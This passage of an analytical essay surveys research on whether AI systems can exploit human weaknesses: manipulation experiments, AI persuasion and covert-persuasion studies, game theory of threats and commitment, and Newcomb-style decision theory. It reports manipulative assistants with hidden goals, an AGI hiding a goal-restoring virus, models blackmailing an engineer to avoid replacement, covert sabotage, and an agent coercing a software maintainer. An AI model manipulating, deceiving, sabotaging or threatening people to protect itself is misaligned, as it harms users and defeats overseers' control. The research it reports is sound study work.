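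Feedback seems more important when one party has to win the other's trust. In Dezfouli and colleagues' third experiment, people played ten rounds of an investment game. In each round, the player received 20 units and could send any portion to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much of the tripled amount to return.

One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible. It returned generous amounts in the early rounds, especially to people who had sent very little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 human partners than a version that aimed for equal earnings. The fair version also built trust early on, but then returned enough to even out the earnings. If someone sent 10 units, it would receive 30 and return about a third of them, leaving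 both sides with 20. The same method can therefore find ways to cheat people or to get them to cooperate.

The method also works on more realistic decisions. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had people use an AI's advice to make judgements such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI gave a recommendation and an explanation of how much each fact about the person had counted. They trained a model of how people respond to such advice, using between 42 and 80 participants for each of four tasks. They then changed the explanations but not the recommendations.

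In the income task, the altered explanations were meant to make people guess high for men and low for women. People's judgements became more unfair in this task and in two others, which involved judging whether defendants would reoffend and whether texts were politically biased. The evidence was weaker in a fourth task, about toxic language. People rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the genuine ones, so they apparently didn't notice anything wrong. When Li and Yin altered the explanations to help people, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

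### Persuasion by quantity

Language models can influence people in a more familiar way, by arguing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, with four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

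The elite debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. Some later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, compared with the control group | How much further the AI moved it |
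|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Another experiment suggests that the AI's lead came from the length and speed of its messages rather than from discovering hidden weaknesses in people's reasoning. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

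The slower AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of these claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI persuaders were not clearly more or less persuasive than humans. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

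An earlier study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities reached a similar conclusion. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that the study tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people. Telling a model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, and no other strategy helped as much. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point, so it hardly seems to matter for this kind of persuasion that digital twins may be poor at predicting individuals.

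Not all of this persuasion comes from giving people good reasons. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up. AISI found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only this last explanation involves the kind of bias premise 2 describes. Someone who changed her mind because there were 37 claims might well change it back if she learned that nobody had checked them.

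The effect carried over to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers came from a company that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

But much of the influence faded. When the researchers contacted people again, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. Brief influence might be enough to get someone to sign a contract that day, but an AI would probably have to keep talking to people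 to secure their lasting loyalty.

These results also affect premise 3, which says that exploiting people's weaknesses would serve an AI better than dealing with them openly. If an AI can change more minds by presenting a lot of relevant information than by any psychological trick, it has less reason to use tricks. It may still have a reason to lie, especially when the facts don't support its case.

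### Covert influence

In all of these conversations, the researchers had paid people to discuss a particular subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. First, 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting to know an assistant built for the study, which could search the web, write code and do other tasks. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued with some of them about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It took the side each person opposed and raised the subject only when it could do so naturally.

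Other participants used an ordinary version of the assistant. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. To make these numbers easier to interpret, Velez and colleagues treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote. The covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21. The smaller shift is too small to distinguish from no effect.

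One cause was that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. This happened even though the researchers had chosen a topic with links to jobs, money and AI, and had added economic news and suggested questions to the home page when exposure turned out to be low.

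But scarcity explains only part of the result. Among people who received a covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, while the open conversation included 212 words about basic income. Velez and colleagues suspect that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument, which fits the evidence that persuasion depends on quantity.

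Timing made the contrast look slightly larger than it was. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but people might have seen their last covert argument weeks earlier. For those with an opening for a covert argument in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving covert arguments was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation.

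A side experiment suggests that an AI assistant with a hidden slant can shift people's opinions when the subject is guaranteed to come up. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some participants, the assistant had secret instructions to present social media favourably. Those participants' opinions moved 0.168 standard deviations in that direction, and much of the effect remained three weeks later.

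Participants also seem to have sensed the covert treatment, as those who received it were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company or an AI that pushed harder would probably increase both effects. But the researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the models specifically to persuade, so a determined manipulator might do better.

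Covert influence looks much more powerful in an experiment from *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The experiment gave 233 people imaginary decisions about what to buy or how to handle an emotional problem. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unneeded product or blaming oneself after a conflict. People rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and rated them again. The first group had a neutral assistant that was trying to help. The second group's assistant had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third group's had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics.

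In the emotional decisions, people moved to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8 percent with the neutral one. In the financial decisions, they did so in around 60 percent of cases with the manipulative assistants. The figure for the neutral assistant is 28.3 percent in the paper's results and 35.8 percent in its abstract, both well below 60 percent.

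An assistant with a hidden goal moved people to a harmful option about as often without the list of tactics as with it. This is worrying if it holds more widely, because somebody could then build a manipulative assistant without knowing any psychology. The assistant with the list mostly used pleasant methods, such as charm and making people feel good. In financial decisions, it also changed the subject, offered justifications and sometimes made things up.

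Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial decisions, though, 13 percent of those with the simpler manipulative assistant and 29 percent of those whose assistant had the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

The decisions were hypothetical, and people might well be more careful with their own money at stake. Even so, the difference between this result and Velez and colleagues' is fairly easy to explain. Sabour and colleagues' participants asked the assistant for advice on the same decision it was meant to influence, and they had few other sources of information. Someone who asks a chatbot which phone to buy is in a similar position, but someone who asks for a soup recipe gives it little opportunity to influence their views on tax policy.

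AI systems have also deceived someone who had not signed up for a study. In 2026, AISI reported in its *Incident Report* that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Out-Law News quotes AISI as saying that this included unprompted deception of a real person.

### Reaching people and seeing their responses

Each of these methods needs a channel, a way for the system to affect what the person sees or hears. The channel was the happy and sad faces in the bandit task, and the explanations beside the AI's advice in Li and Yin's experiments. For a persuasive chatbot, it is the messages. A better argument can't make up for the lack of a channel. Both models in Velez and colleagues' assistant were very persuasive about basic income in a separate test where people had to discuss it, but they could not influence the 40 percent of participants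 who never saw it mentioned.

Most of the methods also use feedback. The bandit adversary updated its model of the player after every choice, and a chatbot can drop an argument that the user has just dismissed. The self-control test shows that an exploiter can sometimes influence someone without feedback from them. But the test's designers had already observed 770 other people taking it, and they still had to show the resulting sequence of shapes to the person they wanted to influence.

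An AI that does not yet exist can't send people messages or see how they respond. Suppose that in 2060 an AI reads the emails of a man who lived in 2010, builds an imitation of him, and tries millions of messages on it until it finds one that would have frightened him into giving away his savings. The AI has completed the first two steps of Dezfouli and colleagues' method. However well it did them, it can't carry out the third, because it has no way to send the message to 2010. If something the man read in 2010 did frighten him, it was written by a person who had never seen the AI's results.

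A chatbot in 2026 could act on behalf of a future AI by urging its users to help build it, and some of them might agree. But the influence would come from the chatbot, which would rely on its own access to those users and reading of their replies. Its arguments would work just as well if the future AI never existed.

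## How strategic weaknesses can be exploited

Premise 2 also covers strategic weaknesses, which harm a person only because another agent can predict them. For example, a shopkeeper who would pay anyone who threatened to break his windows loses nothing as long as nobody suspects this, but if a gang finds out, he may end up paying every month. The man who never visits his gym has a different kind of weakness, because he would waste his money even if the gym didn't expect him to stay away.

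Four of these weaknesses matter most here:

- Giving in once somebody has made a threat, as the shopkeeper does.
- Being unable to bind oneself. A borrower who means to repay may get no loan if the lender can see that she would gain by keeping the money.
- Reasoning only a few steps ahead. A general who leaves the obvious river crossing unguarded, because he expects the enemy to avoid it, loses to an enemy who expected him to think that.
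- Following a pattern that others can detect, such as always serving to the same side in tennis after losing a point.

### Why an empty threat fails

Schelling's insurance company could credibly threaten to sue because it would have a reason to sue when the time came. In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten turned this idea into a formal requirement. A plan meets the requirement only if each step would still be the agent's best choice when the agent got there, even if nobody expects the game to get that far. To check this, we start with the last decision and work back to the first, a method called backward induction.

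Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a simple game of this kind between a woman named Alice and an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can). Alice moves first and plays either Nice or Mean. The AGI wants her to play Nice and threatens to punish her if she doesn't. Miller and colleagues give no payoffs, but these numbers fit their description:

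| What happens | Alice gets | The AGI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Nice | 4 | 10 |
| Alice plays Mean and the AGI lets it go | 6 | 5 |
| Alice plays Mean and the AGI punishes her | 0 | 3 |

The AGI decides last. If Alice has played Mean, punishing her would use up resources and leave the AGI with 3, while not punishing her would leave it with 5, so it doesn't punish her. Alice can predict this, so she expects 6 from playing Mean and 4 from playing Nice, and she plays Mean. The AGI ends up with 5 instead of 10, even though it could have hurt her badly.

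Promises can fail in the same way. Suppose the AGI promises to give Alice 3 of its 10 units if she plays Nice. They would then have 7 each, which is better for both than the result when she plays Mean. But once she has played Nice, the AGI does better by keeping the 3 units. Alice foresees this, so she plays Mean.

This assumes that Alice knows the AGI's payoffs and thinks the game through. If she panics, she may give in to a threat that the AGI would never have carried out. An AI that could tell which people would panic could bluff only them.

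### Binding oneself

The AGI needs a way to commit to its threats. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could do this by changing its utility function, the rule that says how much it values each outcome, so that breaking its word lowers its utility. Suppose it gives itself a penalty of 4 for failing to carry out a threat. If Alice plays Mean, not punishing her is now worth 5 − 4 = 1 to the AGI, while punishing her is still worth 3, so it will punish her. Alice now expects 0 from playing Mean, so she plays Nice, and the AGI gets 10 without punishing anyone. Any penalty above 2 would work, because punishing Alice lowers the AGI's payoff by 2.

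The change works only if Alice can see it. Let *q* be the probability she assigns to the AGI punishing her. Playing Mean is worth 6(1 − *q*) to her on average, so she will play Nice if *q* is more than one third. This is the earlier rule for threats, *p* × *L* > *c*, with *q* in place of *p*, a harm *L* of 6, and a loss *c* of 2 from playing Nice.

The AGI may have difficulty convincing Alice, because it would do even better if it only pretended to change its goals. Miller and colleagues imagine that it might really change them but hide a virus that later restores the old ones. Other agents would suspect tricks like this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. The AGI might show them its code, or let a program they trust inspect the code and report only the AGI's goals.

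People can't rewrite their own goals, so they rely on contracts, bets and witnesses to make their promises binding. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but can't make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked. An AI that could make binding promises would have an advantage over people in this position.

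Alice may be able to protect herself with a commitment of her own. Suppose there is a probability *r* that she will play Mean whatever the AGI threatens. Judged by its original goals, the AGI gets 10 from changing itself if she gives in, 3 if she refuses, and 5 if it never changes. Changing is worthwhile when

10(1 − *r*) + 3*r* > 5, which simplifies to *r* < 5/7, or about 71 percent.

With these numbers, even someone who refuses seven times out of ten is worth threatening, so a reputation for usually refusing may not be enough to deter threats.

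A firm refusal is also risky. If Alice and the AGI have both bound themselves, she plays Mean, it punishes her, and they get 0 and 3. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem in a negotiation over $100. An agent that can't bear to accept less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing. They add that blackmail is hard to define exactly. A barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95 is also making a demand, and a rule against giving in has to allow for such ordinary exchanges.

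### Repeated dealings

An agent that expects to make many threats may not need a commitment device, because it has a reputation to protect. Suppose the AGI plays the same game with a different person every year, and each of them knows how it treated the others. This year's player tests it by playing Mean. If it punishes her, it gets 3 this year and 10 in every later year, because everyone else plays Nice. If it lets it go, it gets 5 every year. Let *δ* again be how much it values next year's gains relative to this year's. Punishing her is at least as good when

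5 − 3 ≤ (10 − 5) × *δ* / (1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 2/7, or about 0.29.

Even a fairly impatient AGI would punish her. But the calculation depends on the game having no known end. In 1978 Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and the chain can respond with a price war that hurts both. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain won't fight. The rival in the 19th town knows this, so fighting there would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

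Selten accepted the logic but said that in the chain's place he would still fight the early rivals, and would be surprised if it didn't work. Other economists later showed that it might work if the rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. The chain can then profit from starting a few early on, because doing so leaves the rivals unsure whether it will fight them too.

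Reputation also has limits that apply particularly to AI. Miller and colleagues note that an AGI able to change its own goals could betray another agent and then change itself to win back everyone's trust. Because it would lose less by ruining its reputation, other agents would have less reason to rely on that reputation.

None of this affects an agent unless it also thinks beyond the next move. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, analysed AI agents that predict only their opponent's next move and choose the best reply. These agents can settle into a pattern that is stable for a single round, but they generally can't sustain cooperation that depends on later rewards or punishments. Simulations in which copies of a small open model played each other supported this.

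Programs have been capable of crude bullying for some time. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, had 58 people play four games of about 50 rounds each against other people and against algorithms, without knowing which was which. One of the games was Chicken, where each player wants the other to back down but both do badly if neither does. The best algorithm, S++, did about as well against people as people did against each other. When two copies of it played Chicken, each tried to bully the other in the early rounds, and they sometimes took more than 50 rounds to compromise.

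Current language models differ a lot in how aggressively they play. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models high-stakes stories, such as a military standoff, with the structure of well-known games. In the stories based on Chicken, the models chose what was best for both sides combined 77 percent of the time on average, with Claude 4.5 Opus at 92 percent and Qwen3 8B at 36 percent. The models were playing against AI, not people, but the differences are still a reason not to assume that all AI systems are inclined to make threats.

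### Reasoning only a few steps ahead

Researchers often measure how far ahead people think with a guessing game called the beauty contest. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Someone who expects the others to pick at random will expect an average of 50 and choose 33. Someone who expects the others to choose 33 will choose 22. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) gives the general formula

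*aₖ* = *pᵏ* × *a₀*,

where *a₀* is the starting guess, *p* is the fraction (here two thirds) and *k* is the number of steps. With enough steps the answer approaches 0, which is what everybody would choose if they were all perfectly rational and knew it.

When players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, most usually stop reasoning after a few steps, and an opponent can exploit this by going one step further. If the average is 30, the target is 20. A player who chooses 22 will then beat a flawless reasoner who assumes everyone else is flawless and therefore chooses 0.

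Language models seem to make this mistake. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) examines how models play the beauty contest. According to HSE University, where most of the researchers work, they tested five popular models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models tended to assume people are more logical than they really are, as reported in *AI models think humans are smarter than they actually are, study finds* (Shah, 2025).

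Newer models have not clearly improved. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models play the beauty contest against recorded choices by real people. The models saw the group's average from each earlier round, so they could have learned how their opponents were thinking. The best two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17 percent of their sessions. How good that is depends on the size of the group, so the comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol won only 10 percent, although it is much more capable than GPT-4.1, so better general reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee a better sense of how people reason.

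Other games show a similar tendency. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of studies comparing models with people, found that models were generally fairer than people, more cooperative, or closer to the perfectly rational answer. We would not expect any of these from a system looking for human errors to exploit. However, many of the studies used older models, and researchers usually did not tell the models to take advantage of anyone.

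People also change how they play when they know their opponent is an AI. In a laboratory experiment, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, found that more people chose 0 in the beauty contest against language models than against other people. Most who chose 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason all the way to 0, and some expected the models to cooperate. These players tended to be better at strategic reasoning than the others. An AI that had learned about people only from their dealings with each other would mispredict how some people act toward it.

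### Detectable patterns

In rock-paper-scissors, the only safe strategy is to choose at random. People find this difficult. For instance, they tend to open with rock, repeat a move that has just won, and change one that has just lost.

Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, proved that habits like these can be disastrous even against an opponent who doesn't know the rules. They imagine an exploiter who sees what the other player does but never finds out who won a round. Their result rests on several assumptions:

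- The game has two players with the same options, and one player's win is the other's loss.
- Every move beats at least one other move and loses to at least one other.
- The biased player knows the rules and follows a fixed habit with no randomness.
- The exploiter usually knows which habit it is, though Blum and Dutz also give methods for some cases where the exploiter doesn't.

The simplest habit is to play whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Against a player who does this, the exploiter tries each move once and watches the reply. If she plays rock and he answers with paper in the next round, she learns that paper beats rock. After four rounds, she knows what beats each move. From then on, she can predict his next move from her own last one and win every round by playing whatever beats it.

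Another habit comes from the gambler's fallacy, the belief that something is more likely to happen because it hasn't happened for a while. A player with this habit prepares for whichever move his opponent has used least. If the exploiter keeps scissors as her least-used move, he will keep playing rock to beat it, and she can win with paper. In a game with *n* moves, this strategy wins every round from round 3*n* onwards, which is the ninth round in rock-paper-scissors.

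Predicting an opponent's moves is not enough to exploit them. Blum and Dutz give an example where the exploiter predicts every move correctly but has the wrong idea of what beats what, and never wins a round. Their methods therefore use the biased player's own replies to learn the rules. The proof shows that a player with a fixed habit can lose nearly every round, but real people are less consistent than these imaginary players and might notice that they keep losing, so we shouldn't expect anyone to beat them that often.

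Language models can now find patterns like these faster than most people can. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. Each game was 300 rounds against one of 15 programs, each with a pattern that a careful opponent could exploit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat the programs with fixed patterns more often than people did, mainly because they spotted the patterns sooner. By the end of the game, people were winning about as often as these models. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model, got worse as the game went on.

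To find out what caused the difference, the researchers had another AI system write simple programs that predicted each player's choices. The program that best described people only counted how often the opponent had made each move. The programs for the three stronger models also tracked what the opponent tended to do after particular moves. People and models both did worse against programs that looked for patterns in their play.

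These opponents were programs, so the study doesn't directly show that the models would exploit people. Models may also be less flexible than this suggests. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) found that models playing rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma used some of the same rules of thumb as people, but applied them more rigidly and adapted less to changes in the game. The best direct evidence of a machine exploiting people in a strategic game is still Dezfouli and colleagues' investment experiment, where the program won people's trust and then kept their money, though it had trained specifically on how people play.

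### Threats in simulated companies

AI models have also made threats of their own in tests. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes an Anthropic study that put 16 models from several developers into fictional workplaces. In the best-known test, a model with access to a company's email learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

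The researchers designed the situation to leave the model little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept failure. They acknowledged that real workplaces would usually offer other options, such as raising an objection. Because the engineer was also fictional, the study measured whether models would make a threat, not whether anyone would give in to it. A separate question is whether the models would have had any reason to carry out the threat after losing.

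The researchers said that the models chose this behaviour because they "calculated it as the optimal path," rather than stumbling into it. Later work at Anthropic, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that stories were also a major influence. It traces the problem in Claude 4 models largely to a gap in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When a model was acting on its own inside a company, it seemed to treat the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behave as AIs often do in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

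Training on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations reduced bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent, but training on examples that also included the AI's ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 percent. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

A low score on the blackmail test can be misleading, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, because Anthropic had trained it on very similar scenarios. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, whose training had taught them more general principles.

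Newer models still do harmful things in other simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which models from several developers secretly sabotaged work they objected to or helped a user hide fraud. The researchers adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, so the results are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

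In one real case, a volunteer who maintains widely used software rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The attempt at coercion was clumsy, because a threat to publish would have lost most of its force once the attack was online. But it shows that an AI agent may try to coerce a real person outside a test.

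### The order of moves

An ordinary threat reaches the victim before he decides what to do. The gang visits the shopkeeper while he still has the money, and the engineer gets the email while he can still call off the replacement. If the shopkeeper had already spent the money, or never got the message, the threat could not make him pay.

This order lets whoever makes the threat influence what the victim believes. In Alice's game, the AGI benefits from changing its goals because she sees the change, which raises *q* above one third before she chooses. An AGI created long after she chooses can't show her such a change, so *q* would depend on what she had picked up elsewhere, perhaps from a film or an argument she read online.

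## Whether a later agent can influence an earlier decision

A future AI can't change decisions people made before it existed, but some of those people might have correctly predicted what it would do and acted on the prediction. Decision theorists disagree about whether the AI should take this into account when it chooses, and they usually debate the question using Newcomb's problem, a puzzle with two boxes.

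### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A woman has two boxes in front of her. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time guessed what she would do. He put $1 million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He can no longer change what is in the boxes, and she knows all of this.

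| | He expected her to take one box | He expected her to take both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), people should choose an act based on what it would cause. Taking both boxes can't make the million disappear. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, the opaque box alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and both boxes together are worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so under CDT people should take both.

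Under evidential decision theory (EDT), people should choose the act they would be happiest to learn they had done. If she learned that she had taken one box, she could be 99 percent sure of finding the million, so her expected value would be 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both, it would be 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so under EDT she should take one box.

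The logical decision theories also favour taking one box, but for a different reason. The three main versions are timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed; updateless decision theory, from the cryptographer Wei Dai; and functional decision theory (FDT), from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In all three, the woman treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure that the predictor also worked through when he made his guess. *Functional Decision Theory* compares this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes little sense to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other stays the same. So when the woman imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and left the opaque box empty.

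EDT and FDT also recommend different choices in another well-known puzzle. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. Under the standard form of EDT, people should avoid smoking because it would be evidence that they have the lesion. Under CDT and FDT, they may as well smoke. Unlike the predictor, the lesion doesn't work out what anyone will decide, and FDT counts only connections that run through the decision procedure, not mere correlations. For example, if two calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

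Nozick said that nearly everyone finds the answer to his puzzle obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which professional philosophers were still divided, with 39.0 percent choosing two boxes and 31.2 percent choosing one.

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually end up richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry gives the usual reply that the puzzle rewards irrational people. A supporter of CDT can agree that it is wise to become someone who takes one box while there is time to affect the prediction, but still say that leaving $1,000 behind is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasoning.

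*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT by moving from the smoking puzzle to Newcomb's in small steps. The lesion affects what people want in the first case and which decision rule they use in the second. A predictor who makes the same prediction for everybody replaces the lesion in the third case, and the last case has the usual Newcomb predictor. Anyone who would smoke in the first case but take one box in the last has to say at which step the cases start to differ. New theories are still appearing in this dispute. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes personal decision theory, which it judges by how well a whole population would do if everyone followed it.

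The predictor doesn't have to be especially good. If he is right with probability *a* whatever she chooses, one box is better by EDT's and FDT's calculations when

*a* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *a*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which simplifies to *a* > 0.5005.

He only has to do slightly better than a coin toss, because the million is so much larger than the $1,000.

### Copies and hitchhikers

The same disagreement arises in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a program that plays this game once against an exact copy of itself.

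Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates. Under CDT, the program treats *p* as fixed. Cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so it defects. The copy reasons identically, and they get 1 each. A program that follows EDT or a logical decision theory compares the only two possible results, both cooperating or both defecting, and cooperates.

The copy doesn't have to be exact. If the other player matches the program's choice 90 percent of the time, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, and defecting has one of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better as long as the players match more than 75 percent of the time. The threshold in Newcomb's problem is only 50.05 percent, so the accuracy required depends heavily on the payoffs.

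A puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit is closer to the case of a future AI. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 when they get there. She can't make him pay, but she can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing, so he won't pay if he follows CDT. He won't pay under EDT either, because he already knows he is safe, and paying would only be evidence that he is $1,000 poorer. Either way, he can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves him in the desert.

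A man who follows FDT would pay, so he can honestly promise to, and he survives. His later choice matters to her earlier decision because she can predict it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this "costless commitment". Schelling's house buyer had to make a bet to bind himself, and Cortez had to burn his ships. The hitchhiker can commit without any such device because he is someone who will choose to pay.

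*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) identifies two ways such behaviour departs from CDT. The hitchhiker chooses a rule for such situations rather than a single act, and he doesn't adjust the rule to what he later observes, including that he is now safe. Decision theorists call the second feature updatelessness.

### Alice and Bob

The LessWrong wiki page explains Roko's argument using two agents, Alice and Bob. This Alice is not the one who played against the AGI. Alice lives first and decides whether to leave Bob a large sum of money. Bob is a program that nobody has built yet. He may do things Alice likes if she left the money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice is certain that he will exist and knows his source code exactly, so she can work out how he will behave.

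Suppose Bob follows CDT. By the time he is running, Alice has either left the money or not. Punishing her would use up resources and gain him nothing, so he doesn't do it. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. The threat also fails if Bob follows standard EDT, because he already knows whether she left the money and punishing her would give him no new evidence about it.

Suppose instead that Bob follows a logical decision theory. Alice predicted him by running through his code in her head, so she and Bob have both worked through the same procedure. Alice will have paid if its output is "punish people who don't pay", and kept her money if its output is "leave them alone". Bob prefers to be paid, so he punishes people who don't pay. Like the hitchhiker, he has to stick to this rule even after he has seen what Alice did.

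For Alice, this is an ordinary threat. Bob's treatment of her comes after her decision and depends on it, so paying would cause him to treat her well. Even a follower of CDT would pay if she had read the code and disliked the punishment enough. An unusual decision theory is needed only to explain why Bob would bother to punish her.

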